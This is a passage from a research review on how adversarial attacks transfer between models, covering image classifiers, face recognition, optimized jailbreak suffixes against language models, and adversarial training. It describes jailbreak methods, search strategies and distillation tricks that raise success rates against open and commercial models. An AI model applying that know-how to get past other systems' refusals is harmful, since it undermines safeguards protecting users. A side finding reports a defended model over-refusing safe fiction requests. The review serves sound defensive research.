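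Awad and colleagues' results for ordinary targets seem to conflict with those of Fenaux and colleagues, who found defended sources much worse against such targets on ImageNet as well. But Awad and colleagues trained their models against changes of only 2 on the 255-point scale, which is the "little robustness" that Zhang, Hu and colleagues found helpful. Fenaux and colleagues took their defended ImageNet models from a benchmark that uses changes of 4. The attacks also differed, since Awad and colleagues allowed changes of up to 16 and Fenaux and colleagues only up to 4, so the difference in training may not fully explain the conflict.

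Studies of other systems also find that transfer depends on the pair of models. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) tested 3,540 pairings of 60 detectors. Transfer increased when source and target shared a design or training data, but which mattered more depended on the attack. The paper warns that a low success rate from one source, or an average over many, can hide weaknesses that a better-matched source would expose. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) reports that under a common, permissive test, choosing a good source can by itself produce high success rates. A transfer score from such a test may therefore reflect the source model more than the attack.

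### The face-recognition test

The most direct recent test of the claim is the September 2026 face-recognition study by Shapira and colleagues. They define the average transfer ratio as

$$T = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\frac{\mathrm{ASR}_{ij}}{\mathrm{ASR}_{ii}}$$

where ASR_ij is the attack success rate on model j of an attack tuned on model i, and N = 7 is the number of models. The inner sum averages over the six possible targets for one source, and the outer sum averages over the sources.

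DiffPrivate, the comparison attack, was run for different numbers of steps to answer the objection that it transferred badly because it had run for too long. The ratio of its success on other models to its white-box success was 0.533 at 20 steps and highest, at 0.610, at 70 steps. White-box success was also highest at 70 steps, so absolute success on the other models almost certainly was too.

The test was small and covered only one attack. The ratio's drop from 0.572 to 0.541 between 30 and 40 steps gives an idea of the noise, and the whole rise is only about two and a half times as large as that drop. The series also ends where overfitting might begin. In a separate run on one model, DiffPrivate's white-box success was about 2% at 10 steps, 48% at 50 and 58% at 70, then stayed at about 59% up to 250 steps. If an attack starts replacing general changes with source-specific ones only when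 it has used up its budget, the harm to transfer would appear after step 70. *Face-Off* found no such harm up to 800 steps, but it tested a different attack.

### Comparing methods and picking winners

The same study gives some support to the claim when we compare methods instead of step counts. Shapira and colleagues' attack, BoundStyle, edits a face through a generative model, changing features such as apparent age, pose and lighting. At the largest edits tested, DiffPrivate was a stronger white-box attack than BoundStyle but had a lower transfer ratio on both sets of photographs. Multiplying average white-box success by the transfer ratio gives a rough estimate of success on other models.

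| Photographs | Attack | White-box success | Transfer ratio | Estimated success on other models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFW | DiffPrivate | 65% | 0.43 | 28% |
| LFW | BoundStyle | 54% | 0.76 | 41% |
| VGG-Face | DiffPrivate | 84% | 0.68 | 57% |
| VGG-Face | BoundStyle | 63% | 0.86 | 54% |

On the first set of photographs, the stronger attack does worse on other models even in absolute terms. On the second, its higher white-box success makes up for its lower ratio. So even the ranking of these two methods depends on which photographs are used.

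DiffPrivate probably transfers less well because it relies partly on fine pixel noise. Simple filters such as JPEG compression restored up to 31.5 points of accuracy against DiffPrivate, but at most 6 against BoundStyle. BoundStyle also changes faces more visibly. At the largest edits, people matched only 33% of its faces to the right person, compared with 47% for DiffPrivate and about 85% for unedited photographs. An edit that makes someone look like a different person should fool any recognition software, so part of BoundStyle's advantage has little to do with overfitting.

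For image classifiers, the evidence best supports the claim as a warning about comparing methods. The method that does best on the source model may do worse on others, as happened with the LFW photographs. This is not a general rule, since the logit loss produced both larger margins on the source model and better transfer. The evidence that more effort harms transfer is weak. The best of it comes from early attacks that probably took smaller steps as the number of steps increased, and later declines in transfer were small.

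There is much less evidence about selecting the attacks that do best on the source model. The main evidence is still Kurakin and colleagues' experiment with photographed printouts, in which selecting the most confident multi-step attacks backfired, but that experiment tested the effect of a camera, not of a second model. An attacker can avoid this problem by scoring candidates on several models other than the source, which is how Miller and Vosoughi suggest choosing a half-trained source model.

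## Optimized jailbreaks across language models

The 2023 paper that introduced GCG reported that suffixes tuned on Vicuna and Guanaco, two families of open models, also worked on commercial models. According to *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026), the suffixes succeeded more than 85% of the time on GPT-3.5 and more than 45% on Claude 1 and GPT-4. These results suggested that an attacker could tune one suffix on a small downloaded model and use it against almost any system. The coordinate problem doesn't rule this out, because the suffixes are text.

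### A test on 13 open models

In *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) tested whether optimized suffixes transfer across 13 open models. They took the groups of source models that had worked best in the 2023 paper and tuned three suffixes on each group. They then measured how much each suffix raised a model's attack success rate above its rate without a suffix, because some models answer harmful requests anyway. They judged the replies with Llama Guard, a model trained to recognize harmful text, whereas the 2023 paper had searched the replies for set phrases.

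Some of the suffixes transferred to Guanaco 7B and MPT 7B. On Gemma 7B, Llama 2 7B and one version of Starling, the average rise in attack success was zero. All three had gone through preference training, in which a model learns from judgements about which of two replies is better. Tuning suffixes directly on preference-trained models didn't improve transfer. Suffixes from Llama 2 7B failed on Llama 2 13B, and vice versa. The journal version of the study, *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models* (2025), calls the transfer "poor and inconsistent". Meade and colleagues did reproduce the transfer to GPT-3.5 reported in 2023, though they saw little transfer to GPT-4.

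Many of the study's suffixes were weak even on their own source model, though the study is often cited as evidence that white-box attacks overfit. Suffixes tuned on Llama 2 13B raised the attack success rate on that model by only 4 points on average. Of the three suffixes tuned on both Llama 2 models at once, two drew no harmful reply from either. Because these suffixes scored low on their source models, they provide little evidence about whether high source scores predict poor transfer. They mostly show that preference-trained models were hard to attack with GCG in the 24 hours allowed for each run.

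The same suffixes transferred well to new requests. Meade and colleagues tuned each suffix on 25 harmful requests and tested it on 25 others from the same collection. On all four models they plotted, which were trained to refuse using only example replies, the suffixes worked better on the new requests than on the old ones. Each request changes the success rate by 4 percentage points, so chance could explain the difference, but the results show no sign of overfitting to the tuning requests. The suffixes also worked on requests about hate speech and controversial topics, which were absent from the tuning set.

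### Did the suffixes overfit their source?

In *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Jailbreaking Attacks*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) measured which words a model relies on when it judges what a request is for. They removed one word at a time, recorded how much the model's description of the intent changed, and expressed each word's effect as a share of the total. Their example is a five-word request for help with building a bomb, followed by a GCG suffix tuned on Llama 2 7B. The suffix accounted for 63% of the total effect on that model but only 35% on Llama 2 13B, where the attack failed. They conclude that the suffix distracts the source model from the harmful words, and that the target model can "refocus" on them.

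The paper's figures fit the second half of this explanation poorly. On the target model, Llama 2 13B, "build" and "bomb" had shares of 31% and 27% without the suffix, about twice those of the neutral words. With the suffix, their shares fell to 14% and 12%, no higher than those of "how" and "to". The suffix therefore still hid the harmful words among the neutral ones, but the model refused anyway. This is a single example, but the explanation rests mainly on it.

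Lin and colleagues also swapped the two halves of the suffix, which cut its share on the source model from 63% to 40%. They take this as a sign that the suffix depends on a delicate arrangement of tokens fitted to that model. But when they swapped the parts before and after the request in a readable jailbreak made by a method called PAIR, the influence of its text also fell, from 67% to 49%. Sensitivity to word order is weak evidence that the suffix is fitted to one model's weights, because reordering would also weaken most ordinary paragraphs.

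Their transfer results depended heavily on the target model. Suffixes tuned on Llama 2 7B with the same method succeeded on 1.4% of requests with Llama 2 13B, 92.3% with Vicuna 13B and 96.1% with a Mistral model. The more likely reason for the gap is that Vicuna and Mistral are easier to jailbreak, not that the suffixes fitted only quirks of Llama 2 7B. Such suffixes would hardly have worked on Vicuna, which would probably share fewer of those quirks than Llama 2 13B, the closest relative.

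Lin and colleagues' own attack rewords the request instead of adding a suffix. It got past refusals at least 93% of the time on all six target models, but that figure counts any reply without a standard refusal phrase. On GPT-4, success fell from 97.7% to 63.6% when a second model also had to judge the reply harmful. The attack also averaged three to five tries at the target. The high success rates seem to support the overfitting account, since an attack with less freedom has less room to overfit. But in the main experiments, Lin and colleagues tuned the attack on BERT, an older model that fills in missing words and doesn't write replies, so there is no white-box success rate for comparison. Those experiments also didn't compare lightly tuned suffixes with heavily tuned ones, which a test of overfitting would need.

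### Needless demands in the objective

A suffix can also transfer badly because the search was looking for the wrong thing. GCG aims for a fixed opening, with tokens a₁ to a_k. If q is the request and x the suffix, the quantity to minimize is

$$L(x) = -\sum_{i=1}^{k}\log p\,(a_i \mid q, x, a_1,\dots,a_{i-1})$$

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Guiding not Forcing*, point out that this formula penalizes many replies that an attacker would accept, such as those that comply in different words or with a different line break. The fixed-budget problem recurs here because the optimizer has to use part of the suffix to override the source model's usual wording and formatting, and that part is of no use on a model that usually words or formats its replies differently.

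Yang and colleagues removed two requirements from the objective, separately and together. One required the model to adopt the fixed wording without being told to, and the other required it to match the opening down to its last tokens. The table shows how suffixes tuned on Llama 3 8B performed on seven other models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

| Objective | Success on source | Average success on other models | Transfer ratio |
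|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 31.5% | 18.4% | 0.58 |
| Without the demand on last tokens | 25.8% | 14.1% | 0.55 |
| Without the demand on wording | 51.0% | 44.8% | 0.88 |
| Without either | 85.2% | 50.3% | 0.59 |

Removing both requirements raised the success rate about 2.7-fold on both the source model and the other models, so the transfer ratio stayed about the same. The logit loss had much the same effect on image attacks. In both cases, a better objective strengthened the attack on the source and the other models, which is hard to reconcile with a general rule that white-box strength reduces transfer.

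The last two rows show how the ratio can be misleading. Also removing the second demand raised the score by 34 points on the source model but only 5.5 on the other models, so the ratio fell from 0.88 to 0.59 even though the attack improved on both. Each figure averages only three runs, and the source score in the third row had a standard deviation of 25 points, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

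The success rate on the source model can also hide large differences in transfer. As the objective covered more of the opening, success fell from 85.2% to 71.8% on Llama 3, the source model, and from 21% to 2.5% on Llama 2 7B. It stayed at about 87% on the weakly defended Qwen2 7B. Measuring only the source model, or only an easy target, would have made the choice of objective seem fairly unimportant.

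I would not credit the whole gain to the search, however.

Removing the demand on wording also meant adding an ordinary instruction to the prompt, which any instruction-following model can follow. Another study's results suggest that this matters a great deal.

### Broad and deep search under one budget

In *Breadth Beats Depth*, posted in September 2026, Xiao, Wei and colleagues asked how an attacker should allocate a fixed number of steps. GCG usually runs one long search. Their alternative divides the same 500 steps among several short searches, continues the most promising ones and picks one suffix at the end. It makes every choice using only the source model, and the seven target models are used only for the final test. The table gives results for three versions of GCG tuned on Llama 2 7B. GJO is Yang and colleagues' method, and I-GCG is another refinement.

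| Method | Search | Success on source | Average success on other models | Transfer ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | Deep | 43.7% | 52.7% | 1.21 |
| GCG | Broad | 78.7% | 68.7% | 0.87 |
| I-GCG | Deep | 29.8% | 54.6% | 1.83 |
| I-GCG | Broad | 66.8% | 70.3% | 1.05 |
| GJO | Deep | 64.3% | 58.8% | 0.91 |
| GJO | Broad | 82.7% | 73.5% | 0.89 |

(The averages come from the paper's figures for individual models, and differ from its printed averages by up to two points.)

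The long searches seem to have got stuck rather than overfitted. An overfitted suffix should do well on its source model, but the long searches did worse there as well as on other models. For all three methods, the broad search raised the source score and the success on other models but lowered the transfer ratio, as the shrinkage formula predicts. Several of the ratios are above 1 because Llama 2 is harder to jailbreak than most of the targets.

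The paper also tested two partial versions of the broad search, for a total of 12 combinations of method and search. Optimized strings that succeeded more often on the source generally transferred better, with a correlation of about 0.73 between success on the source and average success on the other models. The combinations share methods and targets, so they are far from 12 independent experiments. GJO was an exception to the pattern, as one partial version scored 76.8% on the source and 58.7% on the other models, while the other scored 62.8% and 66.0%.

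Several searches worked better than one, but the gains didn't rise steadily with the number of searches, presumably because each search then got fewer steps. Further results with Yi 1.5 9B as the source model suggest the same, but they deserve less weight because, according to a note under them, their standard deviations are placeholders.

Xiao et al. and Yang et al. both ran plain GCG with Llama 2 7B as the source model, using the same requests and the same judge, but their transfer results differ widely.

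| Model | Yang and colleagues | Xiao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B (source) | 50.8% | 43.7% |
| Vicuna 7B | 18.7% | 73.8% |
| Qwen2 7B | 25.3% | 72.2% |
| Yi 1.5 9B | 32.3% | 49.8% |
| Gemma 7B | 1.0% | 5.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 57.3% | 43.3% |

The average score on the four open targets is 19% in one study and 50% in the other, although the source scores differ by only 7 points. Xiao and colleagues appear to have put an instruction like Yang and colleagues' into every prompt, including those for plain GCG. The studies also used strings of different lengths, so the instruction may not explain the whole gap. If it explains much of the gap, much of the transfer in these attacks comes from plain language that the gradient search did not produce.

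### What transferable suffixes do inside a model

In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) looked for properties that distinguish transferable suffixes from others. On each of four open models, they tuned 100 suffixes for each of 100 harmful requests, then tried every suffix on the 99 requests it was not tuned for. These 990,000 suffix-request pairs per model make up nearly all of the study's data, so most of its findings concern transfer to new requests within one model.

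Let v be the model's refusal direction, a its activations after the bare request, and a′ its activations after the request and suffix together. The three statistics are

$$a\cdot v, \qquad (a-a')\cdot v, \qquad \lVert (a'-a)_{\perp}\rVert$$

where ⊥ marks the part at right angles to v. The first measures how strongly the request alone activates refusal. The second, the "suffix push", measures how far the suffix moves the activations away from refusal, and the third how far it moves them in every other direction.

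The push correlated most strongly with success. When Ball and colleagues analyzed it alone, an increase of one standard deviation multiplied the odds of success by between 3.6 and 35, depending on the model. When the analysis included all the statistics, requests that strongly activate refusal were harder to jailbreak in three of the four models. Movement in other directions had a small effect, positive in two models and negative in the other two. Similarity in meaning between the old request and the new one explained less than 5% of the variation.

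These results fit the finding in *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2026) that a vector extracted from one type of jailbreak also weakened quite different types. The paper suggests that many jailbreaks work by making a request look less harmful to the model. If models share this mechanism, a suffix that suppresses refusal in one may also suppress it in another.

The push is more useful for explaining why a suffix worked than for predicting whether one will. Computing it requires running the attacked model on the same request and suffix, and anyone who can do that can read the reply. The evidence on transfer between models is also thin, because Ball and colleagues analysed only Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2.5 3B. Suffixes from Llama worked on Qwen fairly often, and the push correlated with their success. Suffixes from Qwen worked on Llama so rarely that no statistic had a significant effect.

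Ball and colleagues then rewarded the push during tuning on Llama 3.2. Success across 20 requests rose from 1.4% to 2.1% at the best of six settings, but fell to about 1% when the reward was very large. The push tracks transfer among ordinary suffixes, but evidently stops predicting it well when the optimizer weights the push too heavily, as in the extremal form of Goodhart's law.

### Source strength as a predictor

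The best evidence against an inverse relationship comes from Angell and colleagues, whose 33 jailbreak strategies and 20 open models came up earlier. They sampled ten replies to each prompt from every model. A judge model then scored each reply from 0 (a refusal or useless answer) to 1 (a fully helpful answer to the harmful request). If J_j is the score of reply j, then

$$\text{strength} = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{j=1}^{10} J_j, \qquad \text{success} = \max_j J_j$$

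A prompt that gets one reply scoring 0.9 and nine refusals has a strength of 0.09 and a success of 0.9. The difference is often this large. For nearly one prompt in five, the ten replies covered the full range from 0 to 1, so the results of a test with one reply per prompt would have depended largely on chance.

Angell and colleagues then asked how well a prompt's strength on a source model predicts its success on a target, counting a success score of at least 0.5 as a working jailbreak. They measured this with AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen prompt that worked on the target was stronger on the source than a randomly chosen prompt that failed on the target, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

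The similarity measure compares two models' activations on 10,000 harmless prompts. Each prompt has 100 nearest neighbours in each model, and the similarity is the number of neighbour links found in both models divided by the number found in either. If every prompt has 50 of its 100 neighbours in common across the two models, the similarity is 50/150, or 0.33. Rotating a model's activations doesn't change any prompt's neighbours, so the measure avoids the coordinate problem that makes steering vectors fail when copied between models.

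No highly similar pair of models had a low AUROC, while dissimilar pairs ranged widely, so a jailbreak's strength on the source model is a more reliable guide to transfer between similar models. The pattern was clearer among models with at least 14 billion parameters. Angell and colleagues measured similarity four-fifths of the way through each model because that depth predicted transfer best, and this choice will have made the result look slightly stronger than it is.

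AUROC measures only how well prompts are ranked. A target on which every prompt works a tenth as often as on the source could still have an AUROC near 1, so a developer can't use the result to predict how far a score will fall. Some of the predictive power must also come from the mixture of prompts, since most models will answer a mild request under any strategy, and clumsy strategies fail on most models regardless of the request. Strength might predict less among prompts that share the same strategy and request.

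The later version of the study, *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2026), adds that prompts asking the model to adopt a persona transfer far more often than prompts written in a cipher. It suggests that natural-language prompts exploit what models have in common, while ciphers exploit quirks of individual models. Some cipher prompts may have failed for a simpler reason. The 20 models ranged from half a billion to 70 billion parameters, and the smaller ones may have been unable to decode the request.

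### General prompts and fitted strings

These findings conflict less than they seem to, because a high score is weaker evidence of transfer for a string optimized on the source model than for a fixed prompt. In terms of S = G + E, optimizing on the source model adds to E, so each additional point of score predicts a smaller increase on other models. Two of Angell and colleagues' 33 strategies append optimized suffixes, but these come from earlier work, so they behave like fixed prompts here.

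In Xiao and colleagues' results, optimized strings with higher source scores usually transferred better. A higher source score probably predicts a smaller gain in transfer for fitted strings than for general prompts, but there is little evidence so far that it predicts worse transfer for text.

In a partial check using distillation, Angell and colleagues trained models to imitate other models' harmless replies, which made them better sources for attacks on the models they imitated. The experiment used three pairs of models from different families, and the training data included some of the imitating model's own refusals to preserve its ability to refuse. In the pair that changed most, similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42. Better transfer would be expected if fitted strings rely on quirks of the source, because the imitator has acquired some of the target's quirks.

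For GCG suffixes, the gain held at every minimum strength the researchers tried. Fixed prompts also transferred better after distillation. However, the paper doesn't report whether stronger GCG suffixes transferred better than weaker ones, the comparison most relevant to white-box peaks. Three pairs and one kind of optimized attack are also a small basis for a general rule.

A cleaner test would be to optimize many suffixes on one source model with one method, save each suffix at several stages, and try every saved version on models held out from the start. None of these studies did that, so it remains possible that transfer declines late in a long GCG run, as it did slightly in a few image experiments.

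### Commercial models and their successors

Commercial models matter most to an outside attacker, but they are also the hardest to draw conclusions from. Meade and colleagues left them out of their main analysis because a company may have patched its model against known suffixes and may filter inputs and outputs.

Some jailbreaks carry over from one generation of models to the next. In Lin and colleagues' tests, GCG suffixes tuned on Llama 2 avoided a refusal on 27.2% of requests to GPT-4 and on 43.3% of requests to the later o1-preview. The newer model used set refusal phrases less often, so by that count it was easier to attack, but its replies were less harmful on average, scoring 1.53 on a scale from 1 to 5 compared with 1.80 for GPT-4. On a different set of requests, the same kind of suffix succeeded against GPT-4 87% of the time, so the choice of requests mattered more than the change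 of model.

Better attacks have raised transfer to commercial models, but unevenly. Yang and colleagues' changes raised the success rate from 46.8% to 72.2% on GPT-3.5, but only from 5.8% to 13.5% on GPT-4. Xiao and colleagues' broad search raised plain GCG's success rate from 44.8% to 56.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the newest commercial model in any of these tests. All of these models are well behind those on sale in late 2026, and the figures can't be applied to systems with newer training and added classifiers.

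The distillation result may stay relevant longer, because it concerns what an attacker can do with ordinary access. A company can block known suffixes, but it has to answer harmless questions, and an attacker can use the answers to train a source model that more closely resembles the company's. The company can estimate its exposure in advance by comparing its model's activations with those of popular open models, which the attacker cannot do. Angell and colleagues recommend relying more on classifiers outside the model, which a developer can inspect and update without retraining the model.

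## Adversarial training against attacks it was not trained on

A natural response to a known attack is to train the model on it. Kurakin and colleagues tried this on a large scale in the same paper that suggested an inverse relationship between strength and transfer. While training an Inception v3 network on ImageNet, they replaced half the images in every batch with attacked versions generated against the network's current weights. Each attack took a single step towards the label with the lowest predicted probability. At the largest change allowed, the trained network classified 74% of such images correctly, compared with 30% for an ordinary network. Its accuracy on unaltered images was less than one percentage point lower than the ordinary network's.

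They then tried an attack with the same goal and the same limit on the size of the change, but with many small steps instead of one. The trained network got 1.5% of the images altered this way right, and an ordinary network got 0.7%. The training added 44 percentage points of accuracy against the attack it used and 0.8 against the new one, a transfer ratio of about 0.02.

Training on one of the one-step methods gave some protection against all the other one-step methods in the study. This protection did not extend beyond that attack family, meaning a group of attacks that work in a similar way. A network trained on changes of one fixed size became robust only to changes of that size, so the researchers had to vary the size at random.

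### Label leaking

In another run, Kurakin and colleagues trained the network on the one-step attack that pushes an image away from its correct label. At the largest change to the images, its accuracy was 87.0% on attacked images and 76.6% on unaltered ones, so the attack was making images easier to classify when it was meant to make them harder.

"Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale" concluded that the attack was revealing the correct label. The attacker uses that label to compute a single step, which changes the image so predictably that the network can learn to recognize the label from the change. The paper calls this label leaking. A label has leaked if the network classifies an image correctly when the attack used the correct label but wrongly when it did not. The effect disappeared with attacks that ignore the correct label. It also disappeared with multi-step attacks, presumably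 because their changes are harder to predict.

Leaking was easy to spot here because accuracy rose under attack. Kurakin and colleagues then checked an older classifier of handwritten digits and found that it had leaked 79 labels in a test set of 10,000 images. Nobody had noticed, because the attack caused far more errors than leaking prevented. Leaking can therefore make a robustness score slightly too high without raising suspicion.

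### Gradient masking

The 74% score does not depend on label leaking, but it is misleading for another reason. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) point out in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* that one-step training can succeed in two ways. Let ℓ be the network's error, x an image, x′ the attacked version and ε the limit on the change δ. Training makes ℓ(x′) small, which is compatible with either

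$$\max_{|\delta|\le\epsilon}\ell(x+\delta)\approx 0 \qquad\text{or}\qquad \ell(x')\ll\max_{|\delta|\le\epsilon}\ell(x+\delta)$$

On the left, no permitted change fools the network. On the right, damaging changes still exist but the attack no longer finds them, which is called gradient masking. Training can produce it unintentionally.

Tramèr and colleagues found that this had happened in Kurakin and colleagues' network. On an ordinary Inception v3, the one-step attack raised the error to about 19% of the level that a multi-step attack reached, compared with 7% on the trained network. The trained network's gradients were larger on average than the ordinary network's, so they had not vanished. But the error curved so sharply near each image that the slope there poorly predicted the slope a short distance away. When the researchers changed each image slightly at random before computing the gradient,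 the trained network misclassified 65% of images, up from 27%.

Transferred attacks also exposed the problem. One-step attacks built on a different, undefended network raised the trained network's error rate to 36.3%, while the white-box version raised it to 26.6%. The trained network gets 22% of unaltered images wrong, so an attacker without access to it added about three times as many errors as one with full access. Attacks built on the trained network were unusually weak against undefended networks, which confirms that the training had partly just weakened the attack.

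Tramèr and colleagues' remedy is ensemble adversarial training, which generates some of the attacked images using other networks whose weights stay fixed. The network being trained cannot weaken those attacks by changing its own gradient. The table gives error rates for four versions of Inception v3. The last column gives the error rate under the most damaging of a range of attacks transferred from networks not used in training.

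| Attacks used in training | Unaltered images | White-box one-step attack | Worst transferred attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0% | 69.6% | 51.2% |
| Its own | 22.0% | 26.6% | 40.8% |
| Its own and two other networks' | 23.6% | 30.0% | 34.0% |
| Its own and three other networks' | 24.2% | 43.3% | 33.4% |

The three trained versions rank in the opposite order in the last column from the white-box column. However, the bottom two rows are nearly tied on transferred attacks, so the evidence for this reversal is mostly one comparison, between training only on the network's own attacks and also training on other networks' attacks.

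A better white-box test would have given a different result, because all the trained versions did about equally badly against white-box attacks that took several steps or began with a random move. So the reversal is evidence against relying on a weak white-box attack, but it is not much evidence about white-box testing in general.

A high average over many attacks can also hide poor results against some of them. In a 2017 competition, the winning defence classified 95.3% of attacked images correctly on average, but as few as 11.8% under some attacks. Another entry, which randomly altered images before passing them to one of Tramèr and colleagues' networks, classified at least 53.6% correctly under every attack submitted.

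### Multi-step training and robust overfitting

The other way to prevent masking is to train on a stronger attack. Multi-step adversarial training looks for the weights θ that solve

$$\min_{\theta}\sum_i \max_{|\delta|\le\epsilon}\ell_\theta(x_i+\delta)$$

where x_i are the training images. A multi-step attack approximates the inner maximum, usually from a random starting point. Repeated steps make it much harder for the network to do well by hiding damaging changes. A random start alone isn't enough. When Tramèr and colleagues trained a digit classifier on one-step attacks with random starts, it scored over 90% against those attacks but 18% against a 20-step attack. They credit Madry and colleagues with showing that networks can resist white-box attacks if the training attacks come close to the worst case.

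Multi-step training takes much longer, since every update needs several extra gradients, and it produces worse scores. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) trained a network this way on CIFAR-10 and attacked it using ten steps and a limit of 8 on the pixel scale. Its error rate on the attacked test images was 43.2% at its lowest, but rose to 51.4% by the end of training.

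Robust overfitting occurs when, past a certain point, more adversarial training keeps lowering the error on attacked training images but raises it on attacked images the network has not seen. This rarely happens in ordinary image training, where developers usually train for as long as they can. In one study of adversarial training, it happened on all four image collections tested. On ImageNet, the error on unseen attacked images rose from a low of 62.7% to an average of 85.5% over the last five passes through the data.

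The decline began soon after the first cut in the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights. Gentler cuts did not prevent the decline, and the best result reached during training was worse. No single remedy the researchers tried clearly beat early stopping, which means keeping the version of the model that did best on held-out images.

When Rice and colleagues stopped plain multi-step training early, it did as well as TRADES, a more elaborate method whose published error of 43.4% had looked like a large improvement. When they let TRADES run, its error rose to 50.6%. They chose the stopping points using the test images, so the best figures are slightly optimistic, but not by enough to explain a gap of seven or eight points.

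Robust overfitting is a failure on new images under the same kind of attack used in training. The network learns quirks of its training images, so a developer can detect the problem by running that attack on images kept out of training. This check would not have revealed the weakness of Kurakin and colleagues' network, which scored 74% on held-out images.

### Covering natural language

With images, researchers can at least define a limit, such as 8 on the pixel scale, and train against nearly the worst change within it. Harmful requests have no comparable limit, because a person can express the same request in countless ways. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) argue in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* that developers have worked on the wrong half of the problem. They write the quantity that training ought to reduce as

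$$R = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim q}\Big[\max_{\delta}\,\ell(x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

where q is the real distribution of prompts x and replies y. A trainer can fall short by searching badly around each prompt, which affects the maximum, or by starting from too few kinds of prompt, which affects the average. Hu and colleagues say that existing methods have concentrated on the search. A model may then refuse an optimized string but comply when somebody translates the request or puts it in the past tense.

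One study distinguishes model-specific prompts, such as GCG strings, from data-specific prompts, which are natural text that would plausibly lead to a harmful reply. Different models learn from much of the same data, so data-specific prompts should transfer better between models, and they did in the study's tests. To cover more of these prompts, the researchers generated varied examples for 100 harmful behaviours using a diffusion language model, which can fill in any missing part of a text. They kept the 16 most effective prompts for each behaviour and trained on those while also perturbing the vectors that represent the tokens.

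The table gives attack success rates on Llama 3 8B for 100 behaviours from a different collection. CAT and LAT train the model against perturbations of its token vectors or activations, and MixAT combines such perturbations with text attacks. Best-of-N tries many random variations of a prompt. The last column gives the share of behaviours for which at least one of the study's five attacks succeeded.

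| Training | GCG | Best-of-N | Diffusion-written prompts | Any attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 99% | 98% | 100% |
| CAT | 4% | 0% | 88% | 88% |
| LAT | 9% | 0% | 94% | 94% |
| MixAT | 4% | 2% | 77% | 77% |
| Diffusion-written prompts only | 20% | 88% | 23% | 88% |
| Hu and colleagues' full method | 8% | 0% | 32% | 36% |

The earlier defences nearly eliminate the attacks in the first two columns but do little against the third. However, the comparison favours the new method, because it was trained on diffusion-written prompts and the others were not. R2D2 had the same advantage against GCG. The version trained only on diffusion-written prompts resists them best of all, but Best-of-N succeeds against it 88% of the time. So the full method may also have a weakness that none of these five attacks reveals.

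Coverage itself seems to matter. When Hu and colleagues increased the number of training prompts per behaviour from 1 to 16, the success rate of attacks using diffusion-written prompts fell from 54% to 22%. But training on 16 of the least effective prompts gave less protection than training on one of the most effective.

They also prove that if training uses a substitute for q, the resulting error in R is at most 2Mε, where M is the largest possible size of the loss and ε is the average distance between the substitute's prompts and real ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. The bound gives a reason to improve the substitute, but a developer can't calculate it for a real system because that requires knowing the real distribution of prompts, which the substitute replaces.

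### One attack family or several

A cleaner test keeps the training method fixed and changes only the attacks used in training. Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues (2026) did this in *CHASE* with Llama 3.1 8B. They trained a language model to rewrite harmful requests so that Llama would answer them. They rewarded rewrites that got a harmful reply and kept the original intent, and gave the model no examples of jailbreaks. They then trained Llama to refuse the successful rewrites. For comparison, they trained a second copy of Llama the same way on jailbreaks from a single existing method, PAIR.

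They scored each reply by

$$(1-r)\,\frac{c+s-2}{8}$$

where r is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and c and s rate how convincing and specific the reply is from 1 to 5. A refusal scores 0, and so does a reply too vague to be of any use.

Training on the varied rewrites reduced the average score across five attack methods and two sets of requests by 43.2%, while training on PAIR jailbreaks reduced it by 28.6%. The PAIR-trained model improved sharply against PAIR but much less against most other methods. PAIR was one of the five test methods, so the 28.6% includes the attack that model was trained on, whereas the model trained on the rewrites had not been trained on any of the five.

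Variety is the likely explanation, but the experiment doesn't fully establish it. Markasserithodi and colleagues think it mattered most that their attacking model discovered its own strategies instead of copying known ones. Training a defender on an equally varied collection of known jailbreaks would have tested that, but PAIR is only one method. They also used only one base model, so the size of the gap could differ for others.

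Even the varied training was less effective against PAIR, which revises its prompt after each refusal. PAIR's scores fell by only 20% to 28%, while those for three other methods fell by 46% to 75%. Training also made the model less useful. Its score on the MT-Bench conversation test dropped from 7.42 to 5.50. It answered all 100 ordinary requests in one test, but in another it complied with only 44% of 250 safe requests chosen because they resemble unsafe ones. When the safe context was a game or a story, it complied with 8%. Many jailbreaks use fictional settings, and the model seems to have learned to refuse requests that involve fiction.

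### How far a refusal spreads

Wang, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2026) measured the reach of such training directly in *The Evaluation Game*. They fine-tuned a Llama, a Mistral and a Qwen model to refuse 47 jailbreak prompts, then tried 2,999 others, sampling ten replies to each. For every test prompt x they computed

$$z(x) = \min_{s\in D}\lVert e(x)-e(s)\rVert$$

where D is the set of training prompts and e(x) a vector that represents the prompt inside the model. A small z means that at least one training prompt was similar. In all three models, refusals were more common for prompts close to the training set and became rarer with distance. The fine-tuning hardly affected general ability, and the models still answered nearly all harmless requests, so they had not simply learned to refuse everything.

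The experiment used 47 prompts and a very small fine-tuning update, far less than a commercial developer would use. It showed that refusals spread locally, but not how far they would spread after larger-scale training.

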